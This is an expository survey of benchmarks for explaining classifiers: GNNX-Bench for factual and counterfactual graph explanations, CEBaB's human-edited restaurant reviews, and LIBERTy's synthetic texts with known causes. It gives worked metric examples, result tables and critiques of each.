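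## GNNX-Bench and explanations of graph classifiers

Chemists can draw a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A graph neural network classifies such graphs, for instance by predicting whether a molecule is mutagenic (causes mutations in bacteria). The network starts with a vector for each atom, which records the atom's element. Each layer updates every atom's vector using the vectors of its neighbours, so after three layers an atom's vector reflects everything up to three bonds away. The network then combines all the atoms' vectors into one and uses it to predict the label.

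A nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens) on a benzene ring is a known warning sign that a molecule is mutagenic. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, cite earlier work in which 87% of molecules with this structure were mutagens. Their classifier labelled 94.6% of 669 such molecules mutagenic. An explanation should show whether a network relies on the group.

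Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested two families of explanations in *GNNX-BENCH*. A factual explanation is a subgraph, as small as possible, that gets the same label as the whole graph, such as the ring with its nitro group. A counterfactual explanation is a set of edits to the graph that changes its label, such as deleting the bond between the ring and the group.

### The measures on a five-node graph

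Suppose a graph consists of two triangles, ABC and CDE, and a classifier outputs "yes" if a graph contains any triangle. The classifier still outputs "yes" for triangle ABC alone, so ABC is a factual explanation. A counterfactual has to break both triangles, for example by deleting edges AB and DE.

The benchmark's main score is the share of graphs that keep their label:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\Phi(E_i)=\Phi(G_i)\big],$$

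where $\Phi$ is the network, $G_i$ a graph and $E_i$ its explanation. For a factual explanation, $E_i$ is the retained subgraph and the score should be high, as in a retention test. For a counterfactual, $E_i$ is the edited graph and the score should be low, because it equals one minus validity. Kosan and colleagues call this measure of label preservation "sufficiency" in both cases.

Size also has two meanings. For a factual explanation, it is the number of edges kept (three for the triangle), and for a counterfactual, it is the number of edits (two here). Necessity is the share of graphs whose label changes when the factual explanation's edges are removed. Triangle ABC has a necessity of zero because the other triangle still makes the classifier output "yes".

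Stability is the Jaccard similarity of two explanations, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. If a second run returned triangle CDE, the stability would be zero, although both answers are correct. A counterfactual is feasible if it obeys the rules of its domain, but the benchmark checks only whether edited molecules stay connected. Deleting AB and DE passes this check, but deleting AC, BC and DE fails because it cuts A and B off from the rest.

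### Methods and main results

Kosan and colleagues tested seven factual and four counterfactual methods on 13 datasets, and used five of those datasets for both families. GNNExplainer learns a weight for every edge of one graph at a time, whereas PGExplainer trains a network that can weight the edges of new graphs. RCExplainer learns decision regions that many graphs share, and CF² learns which edges to mask. These two methods appear in both families because a parameter shifts them between factual and counterfactual explanations. CLEAR generates counterfactual graphs with a variational autoencoder.

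No factual method performed best on every dataset, though Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer and GNNExplainer because they preserved the label well. None of the seven methods chose edges at random, so the results don't show how often a random subgraph of the same size would have kept the label. Necessity was low, especially on the datasets with larger graphs, but as in the example of the two triangles, low necessity doesn't necessarily mean an explanation is wrong.

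The researchers also removed the factual explanations and retrained the network on what was left. Accuracy stayed close to the original, so they concluded that the explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions. That conclusion is too strong. Retraining produces a different network, which can learn to use the remaining evidence, so the result mainly shows that the data are redundant.

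The table gives each counterfactual method's validity, with the average number of edits in brackets. The Mutag and Mutagenicity datasets contain potential mutagens, and AIDS and ogbg-molhiv contain molecules tested against HIV. Proteins contains enzymes and other proteins, and IMDB-B contains networks of actors in action or romance films.

| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
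| Mutag | 60% (1.1) | 10% (1.0) | 45% (17.2) |
| Mutagenicity | 60% (1.0) | 50% (2.8) | out of memory |
| AIDS | 9% (1.0) | 2% (5.3) | 16% (165) |
| Proteins | 4% (1.0) | 0% | out of memory |
| IMDB-B | 28% (1.0) | 19% (8.6) | 4% (219) |
| ogbg-molhiv | 10% (1.0) | 4% (10.5) | out of memory |

RCExplainer offers the best trade-off, since it usually needs only one edit, but it fails on at least 90% of graphs in three of the six datasets. CLEAR's higher validity on AIDS is of little use, because it makes 165 edits on average to molecules with about 16 bonds. RCExplainer and CF² can delete edges but not add them, which may explain many of their failures. For example, deleting edges can't create a triangle in a graph that has none.

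For networks that label single nodes, the researchers used synthetic graphs with planted motifs, such as a six-node ring attached to a tree. CF-GNNExplainer, which also only deletes edges, reached a validity of 50 to 91% with fewer than two edits on average, and 92 to 100% of its edits fell inside the motif. CF² had higher validity on one of the three datasets (75% against 63%), but its edits were larger and fell inside the motif less often. Such checks are rarely possible on real data. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), the lack of known correct explanations makes it much harder to establish that an explanation is faithful than that it looks reasonable to a person.

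### Noise, random seeds and architectures

Kosan and colleagues tested the stability of factual explanations by comparing the ten highest-ranked edges before and after a change. Adding a few random edges to the graph lowered the agreement for every method. GNNExplainer and CF², which fit each graph separately, were less stable than methods trained on many graphs.

On Proteins, RCExplainer's explanations had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.91 across random seeds but only 0.37 to 0.42 when the researchers replaced the default network with one of another architecture. This suggests that the networks rely on different edges. GNNExplainer scored 0.28 in both tests, so its disagreement across architectures may come entirely from its own randomness. High scores can also mislead. On AIDS, all methods scored at least 0.80 across seeds and architectures, but ten edges make up most of a typical molecule,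 so any two ten-edge explanations of it must overlap.

For counterfactuals, GNNX-Bench compared the edited graphs instead of the edits, which makes small edits look stable even when they differ. In a molecule with 31 bonds, about the average for Mutagenicity, two counterfactuals that each delete a different bond still share 29 bonds, for a similarity of 0.94. RCExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.98 across seeds and 0.94 to 0.95 across architectures, so it may often have chosen different bonds.

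Validity also depended heavily on the network. On AIDS, RCExplainer's validity was 9% for the default graph convolutional network (GCN) and 90% for a graph attention network. The effect of noise in the atoms' features varied by dataset. When half the atoms had random features, RCExplainer's validity fell from 60% to 51% on Mutagenicity and from 60% to zero on Mutag, though Mutag's test set has only about 19 molecules.

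### Counterfactuals that break molecules apart

Deleting a bond leaves a molecule in one piece only if the bond is part of a ring. If the edits had not changed the share of connected graphs, about 233 of RCExplainer's counterfactuals on Mutagenicity would have been connected, but only 70 were. For CF², about 207 were expected to be connected, but none were. On AIDS, 8 of RCExplainer's counterfactuals were connected, compared with an expected 18 or so. The shortfall on Mutag was too small to be statistically significant.

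Connectedness is a crude standard, however. For one mutagenic molecule, RCExplainer deleted a single bond, while CF² removed the whole nitro group by deleting all three of its bonds. Several chemists preferred CF²'s larger explanation. But it leaves the group's atoms disconnected from the molecule and from each other, so it would fail the connectedness test unless the evaluator discarded those atoms.

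### Newer graph counterfactuals

Recent generators can add edges as well as delete them. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) compared several of them with a simple search through combinations of up to two additions and two deletions. On molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, the search changed the label of 65%, with 1.6 edits on average. It failed on others partly because it ran out of time. CF² changed the label of 22%, and two newer generators, RSGG-CE and GIST, changed 34% and 38%. D4Explainer changed 90% but used about ten edits.

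Villia and colleagues also measured how many edits touched the planted motif in synthetic graphs. Only 24 to 65% of the simple search's edits did, which they treat as a weakness of its explanations. But an edit outside the motif that changes the predicted label still correctly shows how the network behaves, so the measure tests agreement with the rule behind the data rather than faithfulness to the network.

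Bechtoldt and Bender built GDCE-I, a generator that can change bonds, bond types and atoms. They use the classifier's labels to train a diffusion model that turns random graphs into realistic ones with a given label. To explain a prediction, they add noise to the original molecule, record the random numbers that would reconstruct it, and replay them with the opposite label as the target. They start with little noise and add more until the classifier's label changes. The same diffusion model scored about as well without the recorded numbers.

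The table shows their results on Mutagenicity, using the same classifier for all methods. XPlore comes from *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026). The third column counts only label changes that a separately trained classifier confirms, and the fourth also requires that a chemistry program accept the molecule. The last column is 100% minus the number of added or removed bonds as a percentage of the original bonds.

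| Generator | Label changes | Confirmed | Confirmed and accepted | Bonds preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDCE-I | 97% | 89% | 74% | 66% |
| XPlore | 92% | 59% | 5% | 61% |
| C2Explainer | 69% | 56% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CF² | 62% | 51% | 51% | 40% |
| UCExplainer | 16% | 15% | 9% | 100% |
| D4Explainer | 14% | 13% | 12% | 60% |

GDCE-I clearly leads, but the program checks valence and bond types, not whether the molecule is connected. CF² deletes about 60% of the bonds, which would leave a typical molecule of 30 atoms with 12 bonds and so in at least 18 separate pieces. Almost all of CF²'s confirmed counterfactuals still pass the check. The confirmation step, which Bechtoldt and Bender treat as a test of fidelity, rejects any counterfactual that reveals a quirk found only in the original classifier.

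The classifier also affected the ranking. When the researchers replaced the classifiers from the original papers with their own, C2Explainer's share of label changes fell from 98% to 69%, while GDCE-I's rose from 91% to 97%.

Next, they took 116 molecules that had a nitro group on a benzene ring and that the classifier had labelled mutagenic. GDCE-I changed the label of 115, and 93% of its counterfactuals altered the ring or the group. In one, it replaced the nitro group with a sulphur-based group. The 93% is weaker evidence than it seems, because GDCE-I's edits are large. If half of its usual bond changes were deletions and all its edits fell at random, they would also alter this structure, which has nine atoms and nine bonds, in about 93% of molecules. Real edits tend to cluster, so the true chance rate is probably lower, but the researchers don't report it.

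Their test on a dataset labelled by the presence of a benzene ring is more convincing. About 75% of the label changes involved no added or deleted bonds. GDCE-I typically swapped one ring atom for another, such as a carbon for a nitrogen. Among the chemically valid counterfactuals, 86% created or destroyed a benzene ring. The other 14% may be just as informative, because the classifier changed its prediction when the correct label had not changed.

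### Whether one family is better

GNNX-Bench supports rankings among factual explainers and among counterfactual explainers, but not between the two families. If a network gives almost every graph the same label, nearly any subgraph preserves the label and few edits change it. Factual explanations then score well and counterfactuals badly, however good the explainers are. The two families also give different information about the network. In the five-node graph, the factual explanation shows that one triangle is enough for a "yes", and the counterfactual shows that both triangles must be broken to change it.

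In a shared test, an evaluator could delete the same number of edges for each method and count how many labels change. Like the necessity test on tabular data, this would favour counterfactual methods, which search for such changes. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that the result would also depend on how the edges are deleted. Suppose a layer averages the messages from an atom's three neighbours, giving each a weight of 1/3. If the evaluator deletes two of the bonds, the remaining message gets a weight of 1, but if the evaluator only sets those two messages to zero, its weight stays at 1/3.

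Di Mauro and colleagues used one attribution method to rank edges under each kind of removal, then scored each ranking under both kinds. In 9 of 11 combinations of a dataset with a GCN or an attention network, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal that had produced it. Networks that simply sum messages gave identical results under both kinds. GNNX-Bench uses a GCN by default, so its necessity scores may depend on the kind of removal used.

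*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven explainers for recommender systems, including versions of LIME and SHAP, under one protocol on three datasets and six recommenders. It includes LIME and SHAP only in the tests of importance scores, so it doesn't rank them against methods that directly choose which interactions to change. In the importance-score tests, LXR, a method that learns which past interactions matter, usually performed best.

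## CEBaB, restaurant reviews edited by people

GNNX-Bench had no fair way to rank factual explanations against counterfactual ones. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) compared different explanation methods for text classifiers by having each method predict how the classifier's output would change if one concept in a review changed. To find the right answers, they paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews, for instance turning a rude waiter into a friendly one, and then ran the classifier on both versions.

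The rewritten reviews are counterfactuals in a slightly different sense from DiCE's, because people edit the review first and the label may or may not flip.

### The reviews and their labels

CEBaB, short for Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark, starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking website OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited each review to meet set goals, such as describing the food as bad or removing any mention of noise, and tried to keep everything else the same. Their edits expanded the collection to 15,089 texts.

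The edits concern four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept is positive, negative, or unknown if the review gives no opinion on it. Five workers labelled each concept in every text, and five rated each whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended one.

The researchers trained several classifiers to predict the star rating and reported mainly on BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained on only one text from each family of edits, 1,755 in all, so that a classifier couldn't learn a concept's effect from the differences between an original and its edited versions.

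The star ratings show how much each concept matters to people, which may differ from how much it matters to the classifier. When the food went from bad to good, the human rating rose by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's prediction by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. BERT seems to give service more weight than people do, so an explanation that reproduced human judgement would understate the effect of service on the model.

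### From an edit to an error score

The quantity that every method has to predict is the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. In theory, it is the classifier's expected output over everything the same diner might have written about the same meal with better service, minus its output on the actual review. Nobody can observe those other reviews, so the benchmark uses the human edit $x'$ of the review $x$ as a stand-in:

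$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}=f(x')-f(x),$$

where $f$ returns a probability for each label.

In one example from the paper, an edit changes "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier with the labels negative, neutral and positive assigns probabilities of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to the original and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) to the edit. The effect of the service is then the difference, (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3).

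An explanation method sees the original review and produces its own estimate $m$ of this effect $e$. Abraham and colleagues measure the gap between them with three distances and average each over all the edits:

$$\text{L2}=\lVert e-m\rVert,\qquad \text{cosine}=1-\frac{e\cdot m}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert},\qquad \text{norm difference}=\big|\,\lVert e\rVert-\lVert m\rVert\,\big|.$$

The cosine distance compares only directions, the norm difference compares only sizes, and L2 depends on both. An estimate of (−0.05, −0.10, +0.15) has the right direction but half the size, so its cosine distance is 0 and its norm difference and L2 error are both 0.19. The estimate (+0.1, +0.2, −0.3) has the right size, so its norm difference is 0, but it predicts that a friendlier waiter makes the review more negative. Its cosine distance is 2, the worst possible, and its L2 error is 0.75.

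### How each method produces an estimate

The benchmark's baseline uses matching, which replaces the counterfactual with an existing example that has the desired concept value. For the lobster review, it looks for another original review with good food, good ambiance, good service and no opinion on noise. A separate model predicts the concept labels used in this search. The baseline picks one match at random and subtracts the classifier's output on the lobster review from the output on the match. If the match were "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" and the classifier gave it (0.05, 0.10, 0.85), the estimate would be (−0.15, −0.20, +0.35), with an L2 error of 0.07.

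CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, is a cruder method. It takes the classifier's average output on all reviews with good service and subtracts the average on all reviews with bad service. It gives every review the same estimate. If restaurants with bad service also tend to serve bad food, the estimate includes part of the effect of the food.

S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four concept labels. To estimate the effect of a friendlier waiter, it changes the service label, keeps the other three the same, and compares the regression's two outputs. Much like LIME, it imitates the classifier with a simple model, but it uses concepts instead of words.

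TCAV, the concept-vector method of Kim and colleagues, originally gives a score for a whole class of inputs, not for one review. Abraham and colleagues therefore use the derivatives along the concept's vector, one for each label, and map them to the range from −1 to 1. They train the vector to separate reviews that express an opinion on the service from reviews that don't, so the estimate for the lobster review is the same whether an edit makes the waiter friendly or removes the waiter from the text.

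ConceptSHAP applies the Shapley formula to concepts instead of features. It keeps only the part of the text's internal representation that lies along the vectors of a chosen set of concepts, and trains a small network to turn this part back into something the classifier can use. A concept's score is the average change in the label probabilities when it is added to the set. This score doesn't depend on the direction of the edit either.

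INLP and CausaLM estimate what happens when the classifier loses all information about a concept. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the service label in the text's representation, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process ten times. CausaLM retrains the whole language model so that the concept can no longer be predicted from its representation, but a related one, such as food, still can. Both then compare the outputs with and without the concept. This corresponds to an edit that removes the waiter from a review, but it can't estimate the effect of an edit that adds a friendly waiter. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) later used CEBaB to test a method that gives the representation a new concept value instead of only erasing the old one.

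### Most methods lost to the baseline

The table shows the errors for BERT with five star ratings. The last row is the error of a random guess, which is the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
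| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The baseline lost only three of 18 comparisons, which covered six methods on three distances. S-Learner had a clearly lower L2 error. INLP had slightly lower L2 and cosine errors, but by no more than the variation between training runs. No method came close to the baseline on the size of the effect. With three labels instead of five, S-Learner also beat the baseline on direction (for BERT, 0.54 against 0.61).

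The baseline and S-Learner used both the direction of the edit and the predicted labels of all four concepts, CONEXP used only the direction, and the other four methods, including TCAV, used neither. This probably explains why TCAV's cosine distance was 1.00, the same as for random guesses. An estimate that ignores direction can't be right both for an edit that makes a waiter friendly and for one that makes him rude. TCAV therefore doesn't predict the effects of specific edits, but it may still measure the classifier's sensitivity to a concept, its original purpose.

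The baseline is weaker than its rank suggests. TCAV's estimates had no useful direction, yet its L2 error was only 0.82 and its norm difference was almost as large. Estimates close to zero would produce this pattern, because both errors would then equal the size of the true effect. If so, the true effects have an average size of about 0.8, and always predicting "no change" would give about the same L2 error as the baseline. The baseline's estimates are roughly the right size and tend to point the right way, but they are noisy because a matched review also differs from the original in its dishes, length and wording.

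None of these methods had trained on the human edits. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, tried methods that did. In one version, they add a marker to the review for a change such as "service becomes positive", then train a copy of the classifier to match the original classifier's output on the edited review. For BERT, this lowered the L2 error to 0.45, from 0.74 for the best earlier method. Training on matched reviews instead of human edits gave 0.63, even though it used almost four times as many pairs. The drawback is that each classifier needs its own trained explainer.

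### Generating a counterfactual with a language model

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) produce a new text that approximates the counterfactual, run the classifier on it, and subtract its output on the original review. The same new text works for any classifier, so they don't need to train an explainer for each one.

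A language model can write the counterfactual text, given a prompt that names the concept to change and the concepts to hold fixed. In CEBaB's reviews, the diner's experience influences all four concepts, so a restaurant with good service is also more likely to have good food. Food, ambiance and noise are therefore confounders when measuring the effect of service, and the prompt lists them as concepts to hold fixed.

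Other concepts should sometimes be free to change. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes to a doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste. A bad cough can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator, meaning that part of the cough's effect passes through it. The prompt holds the sore throat fixed to measure the direct effect of a milder cough, and lets it ease too to measure the total effect. GPT-4 wrote two texts for the total effect. The sore throat was clearly better in one, and the researchers classed the other as having ignored the possible change.

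They tested three generators on CEBaB. The first was ChatGPT prompted with instructions alone, and the second was the same model with three examples of human edits added to the prompt. The third was T5, a much smaller language model that they trained on pairs of original reviews and human edits.

### Learning which review is the best match

Explaining 100 reviews took about 245 seconds by generation with ChatGPT and 0.27 seconds by matching. Because generation is slow, Gat and colleagues also looked for a better way to match. They train a language model to convert each review into a vector. Among candidates that have the desired value of the concept, they choose the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that of the original.

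The training uses four kinds of text for each original review. The table shows an example of each for the lobster review when the goal is to make the service good.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual written by ChatGPT | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. |
| Valid match, with the same values for the other concepts | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. |
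| Wrong edit, which changes another concept | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. |
| Invalid match, with different values for the other concepts | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. |

The vectors should place the original closest to the counterfactual, then to the valid match, the wrong edit and the invalid match, in that order. For each of the six possible pairs, the training minimises

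$$-\log\frac{e^{s(x,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,p)/\tau}+e^{s(x,n)/\tau}},$$

where $p$ is the text that should be closer to the original $x$, $n$ is the one that should be further away, $s$ is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is 0.1. If the similarities are 0.9 for $p$ and 0.5 for $n$, the loss is only 0.02. If they are the other way round, the loss is 4.02.

A wrong edit ranks above an invalid match because it shares the original's style and wording. It must rank below a valid match, or the method would favour texts that look similar but differ in the wrong concept.

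### Generation beat matching

The researchers explained five classifiers, three trained on the reviews and two that were versions of the chat model Llama 2. They averaged the three distances over all five classifiers and 24 kinds of concept change.

| Method | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
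| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CEBaB's matching baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The random match is chosen only for having the desired value of the changed concept. Choosing the match carefully reduced the error from 0.66 to 0.52, whereas generating a text reduced it to about 0.3. For BERT, the three generators had L2 errors between 0.42 and 0.47. The baseline's error was 0.81, the same as in the original CEBaB study, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. On that basis, the generators also had much lower errors than S-Learner (0.74) and about the same errors as the explainers that Wu and colleagues had trained on human edits.

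Averaging the estimates from ten texts helped every method, especially the noisiest ones. Ten random matches gave a lower error (0.54) than one match from the baseline (0.58), and nearly as low as the single best learned match (0.52). This suggests that much of the error in matching comes from accidental differences between two reviews, which partly cancel out in an average. But when Gat and colleagues explained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the L2 error of learned matching was lowest at about 20 matches and returned to its starting level by 100, because the later matches resemble the original less.

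The full six-part training objective made little difference with the usual candidates. When the researchers left out both the counterfactuals and the wrong edits, the L2 error rose from 0.65 to 0.66, and the other two errors didn't change. The full objective did matter when the candidates included edited texts. With the human edits among the candidates, the average error of learned matching fell to 0.09. The vectors can therefore be used to pick out a good counterfactual when one is available, but the human edits are also the correct answers, and a real user wouldn't have them.

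### Human edits as the standard

These rankings depend on the quality of the human edits. *MCCE* (2024), which uses CEBaB to test explanations when some concepts are hidden, calls it the only known dataset with counterfactual texts that people have checked. Much of the evidence on concept-based explanations of text classifiers therefore depends on the same crowdworkers' choices.

The checks did not catch every problem. One edit of a review was meant to make the ambiance bad and reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Another edit of the same review was meant to remove any opinion on the ambiance and reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five labellers gave each edit its intended ambiance label, so both counted as successful. But the first text was rated one star and the second five. Comparing the two would attribute the whole difference to no longer mentioning the ambiance,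 so a method that correctly predicted a small effect would get a large error.

Differences between editors also add noise. CEBaB contains two independent edits for 176 combinations of a review and a goal. Most of these pairs differ by at most one star in their majority rating. That is reassuring about the averages, but one star is about as large as the average effect of service on the human ratings. Even a perfect explanation would therefore have an error above zero. Scoring one human edit against the other would give a rough estimate of the lowest achievable error.

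T5 has a more specific advantage, because it was trained on the same kind of human edits used to score it. It may have learned how to change a concept and also the crowdworkers' habits, such as how strongly they word a complaint. This weakens the case for ranking T5 above ChatGPT. The advantage doesn't explain the gap between generation and matching, because ChatGPT, which wasn't trained on the edits for this task, had an error of 0.32 without examples.

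That gap may instead arise because generators and crowdworkers both make local changes to an existing text, while a match is a separate review by someone else. The definition of ICaCE partly requires keeping the rest of the text, since the diner and the meal should stay the same. But a diner who had met a friendly waiter might have written a different review, perhaps a shorter one with nothing about the service. If generators and crowdworkers both miss such changes, they make the same errors and the benchmark doesn't count them.

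Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change, with edits that altered the writer's apparent age, gender or job. ChatGPT again beat the best matching method, with an average error of 0.39 against 0.59. But GPT-4 wrote the reference edits, so generators may do well on this test because they edit in the same way. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERTy* that matching beat generation on synthetic texts with known causes.

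### Order-faithfulness

Many explanation methods produce scores on a scale of their own, so a large ICaCE error may only mean that the scale is wrong. Gat and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, which they consider necessary for any faithful explanation. A method $S$ is order-faithful if, for any two concept changes $C_1$ and $C_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)]>\mathbb{E}[S(C_2)]\iff \mathrm{CaCE}(C_1)>\mathrm{CaCE}(C_2),$$

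where CaCE is the average causal effect of the change on the model's output across all texts. For a hiring model, an order-faithful explanation would rank gender above experience only if changing gender really had the larger effect. Toker and colleagues later turned this criterion into a score.

The criterion concerns averages, so an order-faithful method can still rank the concepts wrongly for a single review. The ICaCE error measures mistakes on single reviews.

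Gat and colleagues prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof treats the model's output as a single number, such as a predicted star rating. It defines an approximate counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ as a text for which

$$f(\tilde{x})=f(x^{*})+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=0,$$

where $x^{*}$ is the true counterfactual. Averaged over many texts, the errors $\varepsilon$ vanish, so the average estimate equals the average causal effect. Estimates that equal the true effects must also have the same order.

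The theorem also states that any method without counterfactuals can fail if it uses only the observed texts, the model's outputs and the values of the concept in question. Suppose that every review with a rude waiter was written on a phone, and every other review on a computer. One model lowers its rating for rude service, and another lowers it by the same amount for reviews written on a phone. Their outputs on the observed reviews are identical, so such a method gives the same explanation for both. But making the waiter friendly would change only the first model's output.

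The proof builds such a case for any method of this kind. Let $d$ be the amount by which the effect of $C_1$ exceeds that of $C_2$ in the original model $f$. Add a hidden variable $H$ that equals 1 exactly when $C_1$ has its starting value, and define a new model

$$f'=f+2d\cdot\mathbf{1}[C_1\text{ has its starting value}]-2d\cdot\mathbf{1}[H=1].$$

In the observed data the two new terms always cancel, so $f'$ and $f$ give the same outputs. Changing $C_1$ removes the first term but does not change $H$, so the effect of $C_1$ falls by $2d$ and ends up $d$ below the effect of $C_2$. This reverses the true order of the effects, but the explanation stays the same. (The paper gives each term the opposite sign, which would widen the gap instead of reversing it.) The new model also has to respond to $H$ directly, which a real text classifier could do only if $H$ left some trace in its input.

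The positive half of the theorem depends on the assumption that $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=0$, meaning that the approximate counterfactual has the right effect on average. The theorem doesn't show that any particular generator meets this condition. BERT's rating rose by 1.42 stars on average when service went from bad to good, and by 1.27 stars for ambiance. If a generator's ambiance edits also made the rest of the review slightly warmer and added 0.2 stars, the estimate for ambiance would be 1.47 and ambiance would rank above service. Generating ten texts per review would not correct this, because averaging reduces random errors but keeps the 0.2 stars.

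*RATE* (2024), a study of the models that score chatbots' answers during training, finds these side effects in practice. Language models asked to change one property of a text also alter others, such as its grammar or tone. To correct for this, *RATE* has the language model rewrite each text a second time to undo the change, then compares the two rewritten versions instead of comparing a rewritten text with an original. The side effects cancel if both rewrites introduce them to the same degree.

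## LIBERTy, synthetic texts with known causes

CEBaB scores an explanation against a review that a crowdworker rewrote, and nobody can check whether the diner would have written something similar after a different meal. Toker and colleagues released LIBERTy in January 2026 to avoid this problem. They wrote the rules that generate its texts, so they can change one concept and rerun the rules to get the resulting text. Having a language model edit the input gave the most accurate explanations on CEBaB, but it was less accurate than every matching method on LIBERTy.

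### From equations to a personal statement

The rules form a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each concept from the concepts that influence it and some random noise. LIBERTy's CV dataset codes gender $G$ as 0 for women and 1 for men, race $R$ from 0 (Black) through 1 (Hispanic) and 2 (White) to 3 (Asian), and age group $A$ from 0 to 2. Education $E$ runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The applicant's quality $Q$, which the classifiers have to predict, runs from 0 (not recommended) to 2 (recommended). Two of the equations are

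$$E=\mathrm{round}\big(0.4(R+A+G)+\varepsilon_E\big),\qquad Q=\mathrm{round}\big(0.3(E+V+C+W)+\varepsilon_Q\big),$$

where $V$, $C$ and $W$ are volunteering, certificates and work experience, and each $\varepsilon$ is noise. A result outside a concept's range counts as the nearest permitted value. Gender, race and age affect quality only through other concepts.

US labour statistics inspired the links between the concepts, but the equations are crude. Before rounding, an Asian applicant gets 1.2 more points of education than an otherwise identical Black applicant. Toker and colleagues don't claim that this describes real applicants. The benchmark tests explanations of the classifier, not of the labour market, so it only needs texts with known causes.

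GPT-4o, a language model, turns the values into a personal statement of about 310 words. It uses deterministic decoding, always picking the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt gives the same statement. With random sampling, two prompts that differ in one concept can produce unrelated stories, and part of the difference in the classifier's output would come from the sampling.

Deterministic decoding alone, however, produces generic statements that barely differ. The prompt therefore also contains a persona, such as a biotech analyst who met an admired scientist at a conference with family, and a template, which outlines a real personal statement without its details. Another language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, wrote 990 personas for the CVs and derived 1,235 templates from 342 real statements.

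### One applicant with a different gender

A structural counterfactual is the text that the same rules produce when one concept has a new value and everything random stays the same. Judea Pearl's procedure for finding it has three steps. The first step, abduction, works out the noise behind the original case. The researchers recorded the noise, persona and template when they made the text, so they only have to look them up. The second step, intervention, sets the chosen concept to its new value. The third, prediction, recalculates every concept that depends on it.

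One published statement belongs to a fictional 41-year-old Black woman who works in digital marketing. She finished high school, has a low socioeconomic status and nine years of experience. The table shows the results, before rounding, of changing the applicant to a man. It uses invented noise of 0 for education, 0.1 for socioeconomic status, 0.2 for work experience, −0.3 for volunteering, and 0.1 for certificates and quality.

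| Concept | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female | Male |
| Education | 0.40, high school | 0.80, bachelor's degree |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.35, low | 0.80, medium |
| Work experience | 0.70, 6–10 years | 1.00, 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | −0.30, no | 0.20, no |
| Certificates | 0.25, no | 0.40, no |
| Quality | 0.40, not recommended | 0.70, potential hire |

Changing the gender also changes education, socioeconomic status and the correct label. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the new values, with the same persona and template. Someone editing the original by hand would probably have swapped a few words and left the high-school education unchanged. By LIBERTy's standard, that edit would miss all of gender's effect on the label.

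The texts can change in ways that the equations don't specify. In a published pair for the same applicant, her socioeconomic status rises from low to medium and no other listed concept changes. Both statements describe her pausing a family dinner to explain a marketing test, but the new one adds that she has led teams and boosted brand visibility, which might well raise her score from a screening model. By definition, these additions count as part of the effect, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the texts. But a reader who wants to know how socioeconomic status affects the classifier would call them a side effect.

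Some changes may also be missing from the text. Thirteen human annotators found 94% of the assigned concept values stated or implied in the texts they checked, but only 85% in the CVs. On average, they rated the likelihood that the same person had written both texts in a pair, in parallel worlds, at 4.4 out of 5.

### The datasets, classifiers and explanation methods

Besides the CVs, LIBERTy has a dataset of interviews between nurses and human-resources staff. The classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience verbal violence, physical violence or neither at work. The causal graph is a simplified version of one from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In one published pair of texts, changing the nurse from male to female also changes the nurse's department from psychiatric to intensive care.

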